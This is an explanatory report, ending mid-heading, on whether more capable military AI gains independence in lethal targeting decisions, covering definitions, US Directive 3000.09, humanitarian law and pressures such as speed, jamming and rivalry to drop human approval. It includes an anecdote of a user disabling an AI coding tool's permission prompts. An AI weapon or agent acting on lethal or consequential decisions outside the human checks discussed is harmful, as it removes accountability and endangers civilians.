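# Whether More Capable Military AI Brings More Independence in Lethal Decisions

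## What capability, autonomy and a lethal decision mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor feeds, recognise vehicles and people, plan attacks and steer weapons. Some of these systems only advise a person. Others, once a person has switched them on, pick a target and attack it without further human approval. As the software improves, some writers expect armies to leave more of the killing to it, an expectation sometimes called "autonomy scaling". The question is whether a military AI system that becomes more capable also becomes more independent in lethal decisions, and whether the first change causes the second.

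"Autonomy scaling" has no fixed definition. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, uses a similar phrase in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). He complains that myths about the policy hold back the Defense Department's ability to "scale autonomy in weapon systems with responsible speed as the technology improves". Scaling in his sense is something a defence ministry chooses to do. As a prediction, "autonomy scaling" means that ministries will keep choosing to do it.

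Capability, or machine intelligence, is how well a system perceives, classifies, predicts and plans. Autonomy, or independence, is how much a system does in a given task without a human decision. It depends partly on the system's design and partly on how people use it. A drone with the same software is less independent when its crew must confirm every target than when they don't have to.

### The steps of an engagement

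In an attack, a force finds a possible target, identifies it, tracks it, decides whether to attack it, strikes it and assesses the result. When a Ukrainian crew sends a small attack drone against a Russian tank, a person or software can carry out each of these steps.

| Step | A person does it | Software does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A pilot scans the video from a reconnaissance drone | A detector flags shapes or heat in the video |
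| Identify | The pilot recognises a Russian tank | An image classifier compares the shape with a library of vehicles |
| Track | The pilot keeps the camera on the tank as it moves | A tracking program follows it from frame to frame |
| Decide | An officer judges that this tank, here and now, is a lawful target and worth the risk to anyone nearby | The drone attacks whatever the classifier labels a tank inside a set area |
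| Strike | The pilot steers the drone into the tank by video link | Onboard software steers the final stretch (terminal guidance) |
| Assess | The pilot looks at the wreck through a second drone | A program compares images from before and after |

Each row can change columns independently. The Bumblebee, a drone now flying in Ukraine, has software in the lower rows and a human at the decision. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that a person selects the target and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. A decision support system, software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve, has the opposite arrangement. It may find and identify a target that a gun crew then destroys with an ordinary shell.

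A weapon can also take over the decision. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz described to the interviewer Jordan Schneider a munition that flies to an area, turns on its seeker, checks one image after another for a Russian tank, and destroys the first one it finds. Something similar may already have happened with soldiers as the targets. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, ten drones hit a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants whom AI had identified. The account of how the drones chose their targets comes from a Ukrainian drone maker with a commercial interest in promoting its product.

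The decision differs from the other steps because recognising a tank does not settle whether to attack it. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, also requires the attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. When software takes this step, a person has still decided earlier and in general terms, by setting the rule and launching the drone. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. A lethal decision, then, is the decision to attack a particular target, and a weapon makes it independently to the extent that no human decides about that target itself.

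People also make decisions well before launching any weapon. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, separate the decision to begin an operation, the process of choosing targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. Decision support systems help with choosing targets, and Horowitz and Kahn insist that they are not weapons. The distinction is sound, but it makes independence harder to measure. A count of autonomous weapons would not change if an army relied more and more on software to choose its targets but still required a human order to use each weapon.

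### Three dimensions of autonomy

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first US policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, wrote a paper with Horowitz in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that people use the word "autonomy" for three things: the task the machine performs, the human's relation to the machine during that task, and the machine's sophistication. A system can change in one of these respects without changing in the others.

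Calling a drone "autonomous" without naming the task leaves out most of the information, because navigating without human control is quite different from choosing whom to attack. An aircraft on autopilot may fly for hours without human input and still have no part in a lethal decision. Antsaklis (2020), quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), makes the general point that autonomy is always with respect to certain goals.

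Human control over a weapon can change without any change in the weapon's sophistication. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, normally fires under an operator's direct control. When more threats arrive than the operator can handle, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode, in which it selects and engages targets itself.

A more sophisticated machine is not necessarily more independent, since a simple machine can act alone while a very sophisticated one may only write recommendations for a general. Writers often use "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" for rising levels of sophistication, from a tripwire through fixed rules to systems that learn from data, and these labels can suggest that independence rises too. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in a 2019 report that Transformer cites, found no clear technical distinction between automated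 and autonomous systems.

Capability here means how sophisticated a machine is. Independence in lethal decisions means how far it decides whom or what to attack without human involvement. The dispute is over whether greater sophistication leads to greater independence.

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* contrasts accounts that define autonomy as just the independent execution of a task with stricter ones, which require a system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" before it counts as autonomous. On a strict account, only an intelligent machine can be autonomous, so greater independence requires greater capability by definition, and no battlefield evidence could show otherwise. This report uses the broader definition because it leaves the relationship between capability and independence open.

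### In, on and out of the loop

The human's role is usually described in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with a Phalanx in automatic mode and its override switch. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an engagement. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, describes the same range, from systems that offer options for humans to accept or reject to systems that act without real-time authorization or oversight.

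In his 2025 article, Horowitz wants to retire this vocabulary because it implies continuous human oversight in combat, which even conventional weapons lack. He points out that the US policy does not require a human in the loop, and that the words were left out on purpose. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which he takes to mean an informed human decision before the force is used. His example is a future air-to-air missile in an area without communications. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and the missile then searches with a computer vision algorithm and destroys what it identifies. Nobody can overrule it after launch. In his view, this involves the same human judgment that a pilot exercises with today's missiles, and the only difference is a more advanced seeker.

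He is right that the loop describes most weapons poorly, since nobody can call back an artillery shell. But his replacement could miss a large increase in independence. If authorising the launch is enough to supply human judgment, the missile can take over more and more of the search and identification while still meeting the standard. The loop terms work better when applied to a single step. For example, the crew of a Bumblebee is in the loop for the decision but can be out of it for the strike.

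### The US definitions and the dispute over them

The most often cited definitions come from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator supervises, and can stop in the middle of an engagement, also count as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The directive also requires senior officials to give some autonomous weapons an extra review.

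The directive allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. Software could therefore take over nearly every function in the table above, and the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

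The definitions also differ in that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it *can* do, but as semi-autonomous because of what someone *intends* it to do. Missiles that find their target only after launch show the difference. A pilot believes that an enemy radar is operating at a certain place and fires. The missile flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Horowitz told Schneider that no human supervises or controls the missile after launch, and that the radar might be on top of a school. He still classes the missile as semi-autonomous, which the directive allows if the crew's tactics and procedures maximise the chance that the seeker will have only the chosen target in view when it switches on.

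The classification thus depends on how the crew uses the missile and what they know when they fire. If they fire the same missile into a region where a radar may switch on, they have selected only a type of target. Under the 2023 directive, that is not enough. A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, not a model of tank. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls this the most significant clarification in the document. This distinction also helps to explain why Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, treats two "fire and forget" weapons differently. The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, pursues an aircraft that the pilot has chosen from radar data, and he does not count it as autonomous. The Israeli Harpy, which loiters in the air until it detects a certain type of radar, arguably is autonomous. Both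 weapons home in by themselves, but only the AMRAAM is fired at a particular target that a human has chosen.

Diplomats have settled on a wording that depends more on what a weapon can do. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty forum in Geneva, characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and without intervention by the human operating it. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft wording "workable and principled". But Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that, because the test is capability, a literal reading could cover separate sensors and analytical programs on a network merely because they might contribute to an attack. The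 radar-homing missile seems to fall under the wording too, if picking a radar out of the seeker's view counts as selecting it. The wording does not mention the crew's intentions, which are the reason US policy classes the missile as semi-autonomous.

"Fully autonomous weapon" is even less well defined. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding what counts as one. The lack of an agreed definition had practical effects in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the company meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. A Phalanx in automatic mode could fit that description because it selects its own targets. But if the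 sailor who turned the mode on counts as human involvement, the description could fit no existing weapon. Horowitz, who does not object to the company's actual position, told Schneider that nobody knows what people mean by the phrase.

These choices of definition change the answer to the main question. If homing counts as selecting and engaging a target, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War, as Horowitz noted in 2016. A good deal of independence would then have arrived long before machines could recognise a tank in a photograph, and capability would explain little of it. If only weapons that choose among targets no human has picked count, few older weapons qualify, and drones with modern image classifiers begin to look like the start of a trend. If "fully autonomous" means that no human takes part at any point, independence has hardly risen at all.

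### Forecast, cause and norm

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that weapons will become more independent in lethal decisions, that they will do so because they become more capable, and that they should. Horowitz's remark about scaling autonomy "as the technology improves" has something of each, since he assumes that better technology makes more autonomy possible and recommends that the Pentagon proceed.

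Whether machines should make lethal decisions is a separate question from whether greater capability will give them more independence in making them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz demands new rules because he thinks machines that choose their own targets are spreading. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose argument Horowitz reports, thinks such machines might commit fewer war crimes because they feel no rage and do not tire. The two could agree entirely about what will happen while disagreeing about whether it is desirable. People's convictions affect how much independence machines get only when they lead to laws or orders that change what armies do.

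It is harder to separate the forecast that independence will grow with capability from the claim that capability causes the growth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the push for autonomy mainly to speed, cost and resistance to jamming, the radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. If that is right, the forecast could come true with capability playing only a minor part. But jamming makes a drone independent only if its software is good enough to finish the flight; otherwise the drone misses. Capability may therefore be necessary for independence without driving it. A comparison could distinguish the two if the jamming and the pace of fighting stayed the same and only the software improved. If commanders then handed over more decisions, the cause would be capability.

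There are three main positions. The capability view is that rising capability will bring rising independence in lethal decisions. The rules view is that law, policy and command responsibility limit independence however capable the AI is. The separate-dimensions view is that independence depends on the task, the environment and communications more than on intelligence. Someone who holds this last view can agree that independence will rise along with capability, because jamming may spread and battles may speed up, but deny that capability is the cause.

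## The case that capability brings independence

Writers were forecasting that machines would take over decisions in war long before today's AI systems existed. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolated from the exponential growth of computing power to the wars of the next century in *May the Smartest Machine Win* (1993). Thomas Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) predicted that coming military systems would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct and would create an environment that was also too complex for them. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, published the article and reprinted it in 2011.

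In Adams's sentence, people lose control because the machines are too fast and numerous to keep up with, whether or not they judge well. Later writers often add that machines will also decide better than people. That is a separate claim, because an army could have fast, numerous machines without having ones that judge well, or the reverse.

The US Air Force's 2009 long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, expected that by 2047 technology could cut the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting to micro- or nanoseconds. It compared the aircraft to a chess master facing proficient players. It also expected that people would increasingly move from in the loop to on the loop, and that advances in AI would let aircraft make combat decisions and "act within legal and policy constraints without necessarily requiring human input".

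Before anyone authorised a machine to make lethal decisions, the planners said, political and military leaders had to settle whether that was appropriate, in what circumstances, and who would answer for mistakes. Commanders would then set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and sometimes by phase of a mission, much as they set rules of engagement for their troops. The planners also wanted crewed aircraft to stay able to threaten strategic targets in case data links failed or leaders lacked "the political will to use autonomous strikes".

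The Air Force's secretary and chief of staff approved the plan in June 2009, as the service announced in *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The service later replaced it with *RPA Vector* (2014). The plan is good evidence of what senior officers thought likely in 2009, but it doesn't show what the Air Force has decided since.

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) surveys Chinese military writing on AI and finds that some writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind can no longer keep pace with combat. They expected machines to become the main fighters, and commanders to keep ultimate authority without taking part in each individual decision. Much of their confidence came from AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which led PLA strategists to conclude that AI could manage the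 kind of analysis and planning that war requires. The inference is weak because Go, unlike war, has fixed rules and lets both players see the whole board.

Kania found no consensus within the PLA. She noted that PLA leaders tend to centralise command and distrust subordinates, so they might welcome software that lets them bypass junior officers, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* recounts that Xi Jinping urged the PLA in 2017 to speed up its adoption of AI. But seven years of writing about the singularity had produced little that outsiders could see in the field by 2024, when the analyst Jacob Stokes observed in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* that none of the PLA's weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy enabled by AI.

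Scharre described a similar tipping point to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025. Ship defences can already fire by themselves, and he imagined this kind of autonomy expanding over several decades until swarms of thousands of drones fight along an entire front. People would direct them as a coach directs a team from the sidelines. He compared this to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms act within milliseconds and sometimes cause a sudden crash. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody can pause a war in the same way. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* calls this prospect "hyperwar".

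Scharre fears this outcome more than he predicts it. Rodriguez put it to him that the technology will probably improve until a military that doesn't use it is at a real disadvantage. Scharre agreed that war is moving towards more automation and a faster tempo, but said that militaries have choices about how they use the technology, and that human control probably has value even if AI becomes cognitively better than humans.

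These forecasts rely on four pressures: competence, speed, attention and rivalry. Each can lead a commander to give up a decision only if some condition besides capability is also met.

### Competence

As a machine improves, the person who checks it finds less to correct. If software proposes a hundred targets and twenty are wrong, a careful reviewer can prevent many bad strikes. If only one is wrong, the reviewer mostly delays the ninety-nine correct ones and may reject a few of them. The Air Force planners expected trust to grow gradually in this way until it approached the trust commanders place in the people who carry out missions.

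Schneider gave Horowitz a civilian example. He had been using Claude Code, an AI programming tool that kept asking his permission to act, and he kept approving. Eventually he looked for a way to stop the requests and found a setting for it. He said that it had gone fine so far and was far more efficient. He made the change because approving had become a nuisance once his answer was nearly always yes, not because an enemy or a deadline had pushed him.

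Capability matters more here than in the other three pressures. But commanders also need to know how often the machine will be wrong in combat conditions. Schneider could see whether his program ran. An army can measure errors on a test range, but the Air Force planners themselves warned that enemies would find ways to counter targeting software, and a peacetime error rate may then be of little use. The kind of error matters too. If the one bad target in a hundred is a crowded bus that anyone would recognise at a glance, the reviewer is still worth having.

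A reviewer's job may include taking responsibility for an attack as well as correcting mistakes. An accurate machine makes that job easier, but someone still has to do it.

### Speed

As better software shortens the time needed to find and identify a target, human approval takes up a larger share of the time an attack takes. If a crew needs ten minutes to find and identify a target and an officer needs one minute to approve the strike, approval takes up about 9 percent of the total. If software cuts the crew's part to ten seconds and the officer still needs a minute, approval takes up about 86 percent.

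Whether the delay matters depends on the target. A bridge will still be there in a minute, but a missile launcher may have driven off and an incoming missile may have hit. If four missiles are thirty seconds from a ship and the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the crew can approve only three shots and the fourth missile gets through. Speed is therefore a reason to loosen the human check only when the enemy's actions or the target's movement make the delay harmful. Kania thinks such cases are bound to arise and that a human fully in the loop will then be a liability.

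Speed can also bring independence without much capability. Navies accepted automatic fire in the 1980s, when the software was simple by today's standards. They could do so because a missile flying at a warship is fairly easy to tell from anything else. In an earlier interview with The Cipher Brief, Scharre gave two reasons why a country might want fully autonomous weapons: machines certainly make faster decisions than people, though perhaps not better ones, and communications might be lost, for example through jamming.

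More capable perception matters to the speed argument because it would extend automatic fire to places where targets are harder to recognise, such as a road used by both army and civilian trucks. Still, the existing defences are weak evidence that militaries will take every chance to let machines fire. Scharre told Rodriguez that forces have had these automatic modes for decades and have not used them widely in conflict. Crews may have been cautious, or they may rarely have faced enough missiles at once to need the automatic modes.

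### Attention

A person can watch only a limited number of machines at once. Schneider expected armies to have each person control one drone at first, then five, then fifty. If each of fifty drones finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator receives five requests a minute and has twelve seconds for each. At some point the operator must ignore some requests, approve them without looking properly, or let the drones decide.

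Capability creates this problem because one person can supervise fifty drones only if the drones fly, avoid collisions and divide up the work by themselves. The Air Force planners foresaw such swarms under a single operator. Kania found a Chinese patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. The patent refers to the distinction between humans in the loop and humans on the loop. Scharre argues that armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no commander could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, and that software coordinating 10,000 drones wouldn't need those layers.

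But a military that needs fewer pilots doesn't have to cut the people who approve strikes. The first reduction Air Force planners counted on was up to 40 percent fewer operators for transit flights, which involve no attacks. The Air Force could have moved some of those operators to reviewing targets. Pressure to automate the lethal decision arises when trained people are scarce, or when too many requests arrive at once for any reasonable number of reviewers to handle. An operator can also approve a whole formation of tanks at once, which US policy would still treat as a human selecting the targets.

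### Rivalry

A government that would rather keep people in control may let machines decide because it expects its enemy to do so first. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster, a question Scharre likes to quote. In the Cipher Brief interview, Scharre called this a failure of collective action. Each country might prefer that nobody build such weapons, yet each builds them because it fears that the others will.

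Governments would find it hard to reassure one another. A drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could switch it from one mode to the other with a software update. The two militaries also study each other's writing. Kania reports that PLA authors closely followed American programmes on human-machine teaming and adopted the distinction between humans in the loop and on the loop. Americans then read Chinese speculation about a singularity. Speculation on one side can thus worry the other before either has fielded anything.

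Rivalry works this way only if leaders believe that the side that delegates will gain an advantage, and that belief matters more than the machine's actual quality. In Work's question the rival's machines decide *badly*, so the fear could lead a country to hand over decisions well before its software is good enough to make them. That would support the forecast that independence will grow but weaken the claim that growing capability is the cause.

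An army could counter a fast but bad machine by deceiving it with decoys and letting it waste its ammunition, which may work better than fielding another fast machine. Scharre argues that the winners in past military revolutions were usually those who worked out how to use a technology, not necessarily those who had it first. He also rejects the idea of an AI arms race in spending, since AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. Militaries could still race to delegate decisions to machines, because removing an approval step costs very little.

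### Arkin's moral argument

The four pressures explain why armies might let machines decide even if doing so is wrong, but Arkin argues that it could be right. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), which draws on research that the US Army helped to fund, he proposes that autonomous weapons might eventually observe the laws of war better than soldiers do. They wouldn't have to be perfect to do this, and he thinks soldiers observe those laws rather poorly.

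His evidence includes a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, including hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

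Arkin gives several reasons why a machine could do better. It doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors, it doesn't feel fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and a machine need not do the same. Arkin believes this habit contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine that serves alongside soldiers could also record and report their violations.

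Several of these advantages don't require the machine to decide whom to kill. A remotely piloted drone also has nobody aboard to protect, its sensors can inform a human operator, and a machine that reports abuses doesn't need a weapon. The main argument for independence is that it would remove human emotion and bias from the decision. Operating from a distance doesn't remove them, and Arkin points to misconduct by the crews of remotely piloted aircraft.

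His evidence also doesn't match his proposal. The survey covers a counterinsurgency, in which fighters mix with civilians. In a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin expects his machines to be useful in narrow situations in wars between states, and he rules out counterinsurgency as a short-term goal. So the soldiers in the survey were doing a job that machines would be among the last to take over. The unsolved technical problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight. His own prototype had run only in simulation.

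Arkin acknowledges these limits. He writes that machines could outperform people "but not soon and not easily", supports a moratorium until the weapons meet international standards, and insists that a human must always bear responsibility. But he thinks there might be a moral duty to use the machines if they came to save civilian lives. He compares this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies attacking cities should use precision-guided weapons.

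Horowitz accepts part of this. Schneider asked him what would be wrong with drones that outperform a sleep-deprived soldier, much as a driverless taxi might outperform a human driver. Horowitz replied that the ethical arguments against such weapons are then "not that persuasive", as long as a human remains responsible and accountable. Better software can make a drone outperform a soldier, but it can't keep a human accountable, because that depends on courts and commanders. Horowitz was also comparing only how well the drone and the soldier hit "a specific target", and the drone may not be better at choosing targets.

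Arkin calls autonomous weapons inevitable for military reasons: fewer casualties on one's own side, more force from each soldier and a faster response. He adds that international law might still limit them. His moral argument matters to the forecast mostly because it could weaken one of the reasons for refusing these weapons.

### The premise about incentives

More capable machines make it possible to delegate lethal decisions, and they often make it cheaper. To conclude that armies *will* delegate them, the capability view needs a further premise about what the people in charge want:

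*Those who control weapons will give up the human decision whenever they expect the military gain to exceed the cost to them in mistakes, blame and lost control, and rising capability will keep increasing the gain relative to the cost.*

The first half of the premise has some support from people who have shaped military policy. The Air Force planners wrote that they would add autonomy wherever it made unmanned aircraft more effective overall. Scharre told Rodriguez that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield", but he also said that militaries tend to be conservative about such changes, partly because nobody knows for sure what works until there is a war. Horowitz stresses that commanders have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, because their lives depend on them. This gives them reason to delegate to a machine, but only once it has proved reliable.

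The second half of the argument is weaker, because better software can also make it easier to keep a person in the decision. If a program shows an officer the two facts that matter in a scene, the officer may need five seconds to decide instead of a minute. Removing the officer then saves less time as the software improves. Some Chinese officers also expect people and machines to do best together. According to Kania, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, regards a hybrid of human and machine intelligence as the highest form of future intelligence. Rising capability increases the pressure to delegate only if machines acting alone improve faster than machines working with people.

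The absence of such weapons today would not refute the capability view, because its supporters can reply that the machines aren't good enough yet. This reply has a long history. Andrew Herr (2015) notes in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts in the 1960s were already predicting a much smaller role for human performance in combat, and he considers such reports exaggerated. A forecast can't be tested without a date, but the Air Force planners did give a period for automatic target engagement, from fiscal year 2025 to 2047.

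A stronger test would be a case in which all the conditions for delegation are present. Suppose an army finds in its own trials that human approval makes results worse, it has little time and few operators, and a rival has already gained by dropping the approval step. If the army still required approval for years afterwards, the premise about incentives would be wrong, at least for that army. Evidence that armies kept giving the most independence to simple weapons, such as mines and ships' guns, while using their most capable AI only to advise would also count against the view. Independence might still be growing, but capability would not explain it well.

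## The case that rules limit independence whatever the capability

The premise about incentives assumes that commanders can give up the human decision when the gain is large enough. Defenders of the rules view reply that commanders have no authority to give up part of that decision. A court with a program that set sentences more consistently than any judge would still need a judge to pass sentence, because someone with the authority to punish has to do it and be accountable for it. On the rules view, someone must likewise be accountable for a killing in war. A machine can't be held accountable for its mistakes, even if greater accuracy means it makes fewer of them.

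The argument covers only some limits. Armies have many other rules because weapons malfunction or hit the wrong target, and they can relax those rules as weapons improve.

### Who owes the duties of humanitarian law

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main treaty rules on attacks. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" anticipated. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the core of these duties as binding.

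Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* likewise treats the rules on attacks as obligations of persons, not weapons. The duty therefore stays with people even when the weapon improves. If a missile mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the legal questions are what the people who launched it knew and could have checked.

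The protocol doesn't specify how closely those people must check targets. A commander who approves a strike on one tank has verified that target, but one who approves strikes on any tank in a valley has verified, at best, that whatever looks like a tank there is very probably an enemy tank. No article explicitly requires a human to pick each target. The protocol makes people responsible for the attack but leaves open how much of it they can decide in advance.

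Proportionality is the hardest duty to hand over to a machine. Engineers can measure how often a classifier mistakes a tractor for a tank, because there is a right answer. Software can also estimate how many people are near a bridge. But someone must judge how many civilian deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying it, and that advantage may be far greater on the eve of a counterattack than a week later. A program could learn to imitate the judgments of experienced commanders, but there is no agreed set of correct answers to test it against.

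Article 36 adds a check before a weapon reaches the field. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The lawyers review the weapon and its expected use, so their approval can't settle whether a particular attack is lawful. A software update may also make the weapon troops are using different from the one the lawyers approved. Article 36 doesn't set a minimum amount of scrutiny either. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. These weapons raise fewer legal problems than most, but the memo shows that a government can shorten a review without abolishing it.

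### Rules of engagement as settings

Rules of engagement are usually narrower than the law. A commander may put a lawful target off limits because hitting it would anger an ally or widen the war. The rules also determine who can order an attack, known as engagement authority. A lieutenant may return fire when enemy troops attack, while a planned strike near a hospital may need a general's approval. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the target is lawful. Air defence units also work under a weapons control status. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, under "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order.

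Skill alone doesn't give anyone engagement authority. The best marksman in a company has no more right than the worst to decide when the company opens fire. Those who argue that rules limit independence expect the same to hold for machines.

Commanders can turn many of these rules into settings. Suppose a brigade expects enemy tanks to use a river crossing at night. The brigade has several loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target, then dive into it), but jamming will cut the link to them soon after launch. The brigade commander might give the following orders.

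| Rule | The commander's order | Setting on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement authority | Only she may authorise the attack | It arms only after her staff enter her authorisation |
| Positive identification | Attack tanks and nothing else | The classifier must give "tank" a score of at least 0.95 |
| Weapons control status | Tight | It ignores anything it can't identify |
| Area | The crossing and its approaches | A box of 3 by 2 kilometres |
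| Time window | While the road is closed to civilians | 02:10 to 02:40 |
| Abort | No attack near civilians | It breaks off if it detects a person on foot or a car within 100 metres, and ditches in a field at 02:40 |

At 02:16 the first munition finds a tractor, scores it 0.41 and flies on. At 02:23 it finds a tank, scores it 0.97, detects nobody nearby and dives. At 02:31 a second munition finds another tank and scores it 0.98. The crew are still inside, but they have turned the gun away and hung a white sheet from the hatch. The law forbids attacking people who have clearly surrendered, but the munition has no setting that accounts for the sheet, so it dives.

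The first two results support David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, who argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that responsible design and suitable control measures will let such weapons comply with the law and even make the use of force more ethical. The third result is harder to reconcile with his argument. Engineers could add a rule about white sheets, but the enemy might then hang them on its tanks. A person can be fooled too, but may notice that a tank's gun is still moving.

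Better software would let the commander loosen some of these settings. If the classifier recognised surrender and rarely erred, she could reasonably choose a larger box or a longer window. The first row would stay the same, because her authority to order the attack doesn't depend on how well the classifier works.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs how the armed forces develop and field weapons with autonomous functions. The 2023 text requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Besides this design requirement, the directive requires the people who authorise or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Its glossary does not define "appropriate".

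Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request more instructions. Lawyers must review the weapon, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status.

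Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target. The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this extra review:

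- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people
- similar supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The Phalanx gun is exempt under the directive, but a sentry gun that chose human intruders to shoot at would not be. The directive doesn't cover mines at all, although a mine kills without anyone choosing the victim.

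Making an approved weapon more capable can require senior officials to review it again. If engineers change its algorithms so much that it falls outside the earlier approval, it needs both reviews again. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the human judgment standard.

Horowitz stresses that none of this requires a human in the loop. The directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and any weapon that passes review can enter service. The experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the revision as permission to proceed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, and cited a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners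 asked about this in 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever refused one.

One reason for the lack of known cases may be that few people proposed such weapons. Horowitz reports that many in the Pentagon believed the original directive banned them, which is one of the myths he blames for slow development. If he is right, this mistaken belief limited autonomy for a time, which gives the rules view some support. But the limit could disappear once officials read the directive, even if neither the rule nor the technology changed.

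Horowitz thinks guidance on the use of force, rather than the directive, keeps people in the decision. He told Schneider that the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the separate guidance, written by lawyers and tied to humanitarian law, governs human involvement in combat. That guidance requires human responsibility "whether you're talking about a bow and arrow" or an autonomous weapon.

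### Why commanders want predictable weapons

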